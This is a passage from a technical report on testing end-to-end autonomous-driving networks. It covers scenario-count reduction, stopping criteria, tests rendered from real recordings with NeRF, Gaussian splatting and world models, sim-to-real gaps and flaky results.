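At one minute each, the runs would take 297 years on one computer and more than 100 days on a thousand. That covers one pedestrian crossing, and the association's framework contains eight pedestrian scenarios and 58 for general vehicles. Shinde and colleagues cite research by Amersbach and Winner that found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios required statistically and the number that computers can run.

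Engineers have several ways of reducing the number, and each depends on an assumption about how the parameters interact.

| Method | Runs in the example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Three values per traffic parameter and two per perception parameter | 5,184 | Values in between give the same result under all conditions |
| Every pair of values in at least one run | At least 100 | No failure needs three or more particular values |
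| Every triple of values in at least one run | At least 1,000 | No failure needs four or more particular values |
| One condition for each physical mechanism, here three instead of six | 1,250,000 | Conditions with the same mechanism have the same effect on driving |
| Perception and planning tested separately | 25,625 | Perception conditions affect only perception, and traffic parameters only planning |

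Covering every pair is efficient because a single run with ten parameters contains 45 pairs. But glare failures may need more than two values at once. Suppose the network fails only when the sun is at its lowest value and directly behind the pedestrian, the clothing is as pale as the range allows, and the car is driving at one of the three highest speeds. That describes

0.3 × 0.2³ = 0.24%

of all combinations. If 130 runs cover every pair and are otherwise random, there is only about a 27% chance that they include such a case. At least 1,000 runs that covered every triple would contain between two and three such cases on average, but even they would not guarantee one.

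Testing perception and planning separately saves the most effort without reducing the number of values tested for each parameter, because the number of tests becomes the sum of 10,000 and 15,625 instead of their product. Elster and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Christian Amersbach, who divided a driving system into six functional layers and argued that most parameters affect only some of them. This approach suits a modular stack, although distance affects both perception and planning even there. For an end-to-end network, a tester would have to show by experiment that the two groups of parameters do not interact.

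Elster and colleagues propose another reduction: removing positions from which the sensors cannot detect anything. In their example, a car with radar-based emergency braking approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk. They calculated the region in which the radar can detect the pedestrian and started the car at the edge of that region. The pedestrian begins to walk only when the car reaches a set distance. This reduced the number of position combinations from 7,413,705 to 24,531, a factor of about 300.

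The assumption behind this is sound for an emergency brake, since an object that the radar cannot detect has no influence on the brake, but it is doubtful for an end-to-end planner. The planner that drove from memories of earlier trips slowed down at a motorway merge whether or not another car was there, so it began slowing before there was anything to detect. The method also leaves out objects that emit radiation at the sensor's own wavelengths, such as the sun in the case of a camera. Elster and colleagues say these objects need separate treatment.

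Random sampling needs no assumption about interactions, but it can miss a rare combination. To turn the results into a failure rate on the road, the tester also has to know how common low sun is, and simple estimates can be misleading. Suppose 15% of driving is done with the sun below 15 degrees, half of that in clear weather, and 11% of directions are within 20 degrees of the sun. Multiplying these shares suggests that all three conditions hold for 0.8% of driving. Someone who commutes east every morning and west every evening will encounter low sun far more often than that.

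### Deciding when the list is long enough

Since no list can contain everything, a company has to decide when to stop. In their interviews, published in July 2026, Song and colleagues found no established method for this. Instead, testers combine several criteria:

- Requirements that the team set before the tests.
- Measures of performance and coverage.
- Accumulated mileage, with the system moving to the next release phase after a set distance.
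- The judgement of experienced engineers when the numbers leave the decision open.
- The time and equipment available.

Two interviewees described a form of saturation, in which a team proceeds once it has collected enough driving data and the system still behaves as expected. One of them added that it is difficult to say how much road data is enough. Saturation works best for common conditions, because a condition that occurs once every 100,000 kilometres has a 14% chance of not appearing in 200,000 kilometres of test driving. Engineers may also miss a learned association in their recordings, because a car looks the same whether it brakes for the right or the wrong reason.

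Another interviewee warned that automatically generated critical scenarios, which testers use to extend their lists, can become unrealistic. Two interviewees also said that established safety arguments are harder to apply to complex learned systems, particularly when a company has to justify its choice of scenarios and environmental conditions. Nobody in the study reported a generally effective solution. These are the interviewees' own accounts of their work, which the researchers did not observe directly, and other companies may have better methods that they keep confidential.

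## Test scenes rendered from real recordings

A list of perception conditions helps only if testers can produce images that show them. A proving ground allows perhaps 15 low-sun runs in an evening, and CARLA's images only partly resemble a real street. A second proposal keeps the logical scenario and renders its images from recordings of real drives. The planner's choices then affect the next frame, which they did not in the tests that erased pedestrians from street recordings.

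### From a recorded drive to a crash test

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, built their test around a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that stores one street scene. For any point in space and any viewing direction, it returns a colour and an opacity. To compute a pixel, the program follows the line of sight from the camera in short steps and adds up the colours:

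pixel = Σ Tᵢ aᵢ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the colour at step i, aᵢ is the opacity there (0 for clear air, 1 for a solid surface), and Tᵢ is the share of light from that step that reaches the camera. Training adjusts the network until its pictures match the recorded ones. The program can then render the street from positions the recording car never occupied.

Each moving vehicle has a box of its own, and moving the box moves the vehicle in the pictures. Ljungbergh and colleagues used this to turn ordinary nuScenes drives into crash situations modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars:

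1. They trained the renderer on about 20 seconds of driving.
2. They removed every moving road user from the scene.
3. They picked one of these vehicles that the recording showed closely enough and from the necessary angles.
4. They placed it so that a collision would follow after about four seconds if the test vehicle kept its speed and steering.
5. They varied its position, angle and speed at random within set ranges and ran each scenario 100 times.

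The last step turns each scene into a logical scenario in which the inserted vehicle stands still in the lane, drives toward the test vehicle in the same lane, or crosses from the side.

During a run, the renderer produces camera images for the vehicle's current position, and the network plans a path from them. A controller converts the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model moves the car. The renderer then starts again from the new position. A run without a collision earns 5 points. A run with one earns

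4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ)

where vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ is the impact speed if the vehicle had done nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

### UniAD and VAD on a collision course

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested two end-to-end networks from 2023, UniAD and VAD. They ran each network with and without a correction step that pushes the planned path away from areas the network predicts will be occupied. This step is normally part of UniAD but not VAD. The researchers also tested a simple rule that keeps the speed constant and brakes when the network's detections show an object less than two seconds ahead.

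| Planner | Collisions, stationary | Collisions, frontal | Collisions, side | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network alone | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 0.73 |
| VAD, network alone | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 0.66 |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 1.84 |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 2.75 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 2.65 |
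| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 2.67 |

The scores also show how little the networks braked. In the stationary scenarios, UniAD on its own scored 0.84. The 12.2% of runs without a collision account for 0.61 of that, which leaves 0.23 for the other 87.8%, or 0.26 points per collision. On average, UniAD therefore hit the stationary vehicle only about 7% slower than if it had done nothing.

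The braking rule is the most useful control in the experiment. It used the same rendered images and detections and stopped for the stationary vehicle in more than 90% of runs, so the rendering did not hide the vehicle. At 5 to 15 metres, UniAD detected the inserted vehicle in 83% to 97% of cases, depending on the scenario. Like TF++ on the blocked road in Fail2Drive, UniAD detected the obstacle and drove on. The rendering may still have disturbed the planning part of the network but not detection.

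These figures are out of date, since both networks are from 2023. They also provide little evidence about the effects of appearance, because all the scenarios come from 14 recordings, and the 100 runs of each vary positions and speeds but not light or background. Even if the researchers had drawn the 14 at random, a condition present in 5% of drives would have had a 49% chance of appearing in none of them. The renderer could not reproduce rain accurately, and the tests left out pedestrians because it could handle only rigid objects.

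### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du et al., 2025) replaces the stored scene with an image generator that draws a street from a map, the boxes of nearby road users and a text description of the weather and time of day. Each test runs the same stretch of recorded traffic twice. In the first run, the network drives while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Before the second, a prediction model proposes 32 paths for one of those vehicles, and the program picks the one that is most plausible, smooth and likely to cause an early collision with the path the network just drove.

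Across 500 stretches, UniAD's completion rate fell from 86.7% to 39.8%, and VAD's from 80.6% to 40.8%. The same generator made the images in both runs, so the changed traffic accounts for the drop. But the program tailored each attack to the network under test, so UniAD and VAD faced different paths, and the completion rates under attack describe near-worst cases.

The generated images could still have made crashes in the attacks more likely. Geng and colleagues ran UniAD's detector on real nuScenes images and on generated versions of the same scenes, and its average precision fell from 37.9 to 18.5. They attribute a typical crash to the other vehicle's behaviour, not to image quality, but a network that detects vehicles half as well may also miss an aggressive cut-in. Running the NeuroNCAP braking rule on the same images would help separate the two explanations.

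*DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes its traffic from real recordings and renders the images in CARLA. The 800 scenes come from cameras on masts at 15 junctions in Beijing, and the researchers modelled each junction with its buildings, weather and time of day. After training on other scenes from the same simulator, UniAD succeeded in 47% of the test scenes and VAD in 35%. A detector trained on DriveE2E images scored 0.632 on DriveE2E but only 0.129 on nuScenes, where a detector trained on nuScenes scored 0.591. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the difference in sensors, which also arises between two real cars with different cameras.

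The newest of these tests is *DecoupleGS*, by Li, Ni and colleagues (2026). It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of coloured, semi-transparent blobs that a computer can draw faster than a NeRF. The street and the vehicles are separate clouds, so testers can add vehicles freely. Li, Ni and colleagues ran 50 episodes at each of four difficulty levels:

| Level | Light | Vehicles nearby | Behaviour of other drivers | UniAD success | VAD success |
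|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Clear day | 1–3 | Steady | 85.0% | 81.5% |
| Medium | Day or overcast | 4–8 | Yielding, smooth lane changes | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| Hard | Dusk, dawn or heavy overcast | 9–15 | Close cut-ins | 52.0% | 41.0% |
| Extreme | Night or glare | More than 15 | Sudden braking, swerving | 31.0% | 22.0% |

Light, traffic density and behaviour all change from one row to the next, so the same success rates could come from a planner that fails only in dense traffic or from one that fails only in the dark. The table shows that the planners get worse, but a developer cannot tell from it whether to work on night driving or on cut-ins.

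The effect of traffic would be easy to isolate. A tester could run all four traffic densities on one daylight street with steady drivers, which would take 200 episodes, as many as the original test. The effect of light is harder to isolate because the relighting method that Li, Ni and colleagues describe adjusts inserted vehicles to the light of the recorded street but doesn't change the street's own light. Switching from noon to dusk therefore usually requires a different street, unless someone has recorded the same one at both times.

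### The renderer as an unlisted variable

The verdict V(θ, φ) now depends on a third argument, the renderer r. On the road, r is a real camera filming a real street, but in the test it is a program with its own faults. A logical scenario does not include the renderer among its parameters.

A faulty renderer can cause a false failure when the network reacts to something that isn't on the road, such as a smeared car door. It can also cause a false pass when the image lacks a cue that would mislead the network on the road. Li, Ni and colleagues say that their relighting may struggle with cast shadows and mirror-like reflections. A network that brakes for shadows could therefore pass every test in DecoupleGS, and the level with glare relies on an effect the method may not reproduce well.

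Rendering errors can also grow during a run. Ljungbergh and colleagues found visible artefacts when the vehicle strayed far from the recorded path and when another object was very close. Both conditions are typical of the last second before a crash or a sharp swerve to avoid one, when the test result is decided.

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a real car in closed loop. On a 450-metre residential street in Munich, a small end-to-end network steered a research vehicle past parked cars while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The researchers then rebuilt the street in CARLA and ran the same network there, once with CARLA's own images and once with images from Gaussian splatting.

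| Measure | Real street | Splatted images | CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of positions outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | Not measured |
| Average distance outside it, when outside | 0 m | 0.49 m | Not measured |
| Average steering jitter | 1.17 rad/s | 0.87 rad/s | Not measured |

With CARLA's images the network covered only 20% to 23% of the route, although it drove the real street without trouble. A tester with no access to the real street would have recorded three failures that did not reflect how the network drove there. The splatted images gave the right pass/fail result, but the vehicle was outside the corridor for two thirds of the route and steered more smoothly than in reality. It was outside by about half a metre, which matters on a street that parked cars already narrow. With three runs each, the true failure rate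 on the real street or with splatted images could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The simulation also had no moving traffic, so the experiment does not cover cut-ins.

### How large the gap is in recorded scenes

Most other comparisons avoid the cost of a real car by running a network on a recorded frame and on a rendered copy. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, gives results for LTF, which its developers had trained only on real images. The table collects the main results:

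| Test | Network | Measure | Real images | Rendered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ljungbergh and colleagues | UniAD | Path error after 3 seconds | 1.16 m | 1.24 m |
| Ljungbergh and colleagues | VAD | Path error after 3 seconds | 1.01 m | 1.16 m |
| Li, Ni and colleagues | UniAD | Average path error | 0.76 m | 0.82 m |
| *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* | LTF | Accuracy of the road map it draws | 46.0 | 37.6 |
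| *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* | LTF | Driving score | 62.3 | 61.0 |

The small differences in path error don't show that the plans were similar, because path error measures only the distance from the human driver's path. If UniAD's plan ended 1.16 metres to the left of that path with real images and 1.24 metres to the right with rendered ones, the errors would differ by 8 centimetres but the plans would end 2.4 metres apart. A tester needs the distance between the two plans, or a count of the scenes in which the verdict changed.

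LTF's map became clearly worse on rendered images, while its driving score hardly changed. The rendering may be good enough for planning, or the score may depend little on what the cameras show. The second explanation is a serious possibility for NAVSIM, where a planner driving from memories of earlier trips scored nearly as well as one with cameras.

*RealEngine* (2025) reports a gap of about 1% between driving scores on real and simulated input. That figure covers only sequences with a score above zero, so it excludes the largest gaps, such as when a planner scores 90 on the real images and 0 on the rendered ones. Li, Ni and colleagues got a less favourable result for the same simulator, with UniAD's average path error rising from 0.76 to 1.15 metres. They were comparing it with their own product and used a different planner and measure, so neither figure establishes the size of the gap.

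Li, Ni and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in several simulators and obtained driving scores of 0.884 in DecoupleGS, 0.748 in OASim and 0.682 in RealEngine. They present the highest score as an advantage. But the scores do not show which simulator is right, because these runs had no real drive for comparison and a simulator that makes driving too easy could also score highest.

*Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) addresses part of this problem with 50 recorded clips of car-following and cut-ins, in which the same onboard software drove first on the road and then in simulation. One version of the simulation used rendered images, and the other skipped the cameras and used the detections from the real drive. Both versions have the same simulated traffic and vehicle, so any extra drift in the first comes from the images or the perception software.

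*RAP* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong case that textures and lighting are unnecessary for training a planner, because driving depends on geometry and motion. Its planner learned partly from simplified drawings of traffic and ranked first on four benchmarks. But training also needed a step that aligns the network's internal features for drawings with those for real images, which suggests that a network does not ignore the difference by itself. A tester who receives a finished network cannot assume that its developer took that step, so the tests may still need realistic images.

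### Identical runs with different verdicts

Three runs of the Munich simulation with CARLA's images used the same settings, but two ended off the road and one in a crash. Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same input. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports flaky results in 1% to 5% of simulated tests, depending on the definition of a failure. The researchers discarded those tests.

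The causes lie partly in the simulator and partly in the system under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several for a small mobile robot with a neural controller, including the physics engine, rounding, the order of events, image processing and fluctuations in the network's computing time. Ljungbergh and colleagues used a fixed random seed, but this does not necessarily control the fluctuations in computing time.

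Flaky scenarios add noise to paired tests. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios in clear weather and again in fog, and 30 of them are flaky, with an even chance of passing each time. About 15 of those will change verdict by chance. If fog turns 10 other passes into failures, the tester sees about 25 changed verdicts, most of them noise. The overall failure rate is more reliable, because the flaky scenarios change in both directions about equally often and the net increase is still about 10. The tester has to repeat the runs to find out which 10 scenarios fog affected.

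*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a method that runs tests on two simulators and prioritizes the results on which they agree. This reduces noise, but it may hide an end-to-end network's dependence on appearance, since the results may disagree because the simulators' images look different. Discarding flaky tests may similarly hide that a network is close to its failure boundary, where it will pass some runs and fail others.

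### One scene under many appearances

A reconstruction shows a street as it looked on the day of the recording. Generative world models, which produce video from learned patterns, can change how the street looks. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that runs in closed loop, built because the captured data limit what a reconstruction can show in new or very dynamic scenes.

Waymo (2026) comes closest to the test that logical scenarios lack. Its World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can set the road layout and other road users, and can change the time of day or weather with a text instruction. Waymo shows a scene at six times of day, from dawn to night, and in five kinds of weather. Combining these conditions would give 30 versions of one cut-in with the same starting speeds and gaps. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report*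 (2025) describes a similar model that accepts structured settings and can produce common and rare driving scenes.

There is little evidence that driving results in these models match results on the road. Waymo's announcement includes no comparison between real and simulated drives. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claims that simulated tests in its later model, GAIA-3, closely mirror real driving results and that testers now reject a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. According to EVMagz, the claimed agreement with real driving comes from early internal tests. The independent measurements cover older, smaller research models. Geng and colleagues, for instance, ran UniAD on images from two rival generators and got detection precisions of 14.5 and 16.4, compared with 37.9 on real images.

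A text instruction is also less precise than a parameter. A generator that has learned rain from real videos may add umbrellas, shift a parked car or dim the headlights of the car cutting in. Before comparing verdicts, a tester would have to check that the road users have the same positions, sizes and speeds in all 30 versions. Rain also lengthens the braking distance, which the test reflects only if the vehicle model changes along with the images.

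### What can be varied and what stays unsampled

With a good generator, testers can treat appearance as a test variable and run paired tests on it. They can also generate a new, unspecified background for each run, which exposes the network to exit signs, shop fronts and parked trailers that nobody thought to put in a parameter list. A learned association can then show up as a cluster of failures, which testers can examine afterward.

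The resulting failure rate applies to the mix of scenes the generator produces. If the network fails in low sun and the generator produces low sun less often than drivers encounter it, the rate will be too low, as it was for the tester who underestimated adverse conditions in the constructed cut-in. The tester can correct this by labelling the scenes and reweighting them, but only for cues that have labels.

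A scene rebuilt from one car's cameras also lacks the road users that the car could not see. Yu and colleagues simulated this loss by deleting the road users hidden from the test vehicle's cameras during the recorded drive. VAD's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9 and UniAD's from 77.6 to 78.5, while the score of a weaker planner, TCP, fell. The effect is small, but it made the test easier for the two stronger planners.

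Rendering errors that cause false failures are easier to find than those that cause false passes. An engineer can repeat a rendered failure on a proving ground and discard it if the real car handles the scene. But engineers have no reason to recheck a rendered pass, so a missing shadow or reflection can go unnoticed through any number of runs. To find such cases, a tester has to render scenes in which the network failed on real roads and check whether it fails again. Doing this for the Tesla crashes in glare and fog would require each car's recordings and software version, neither of which is public.
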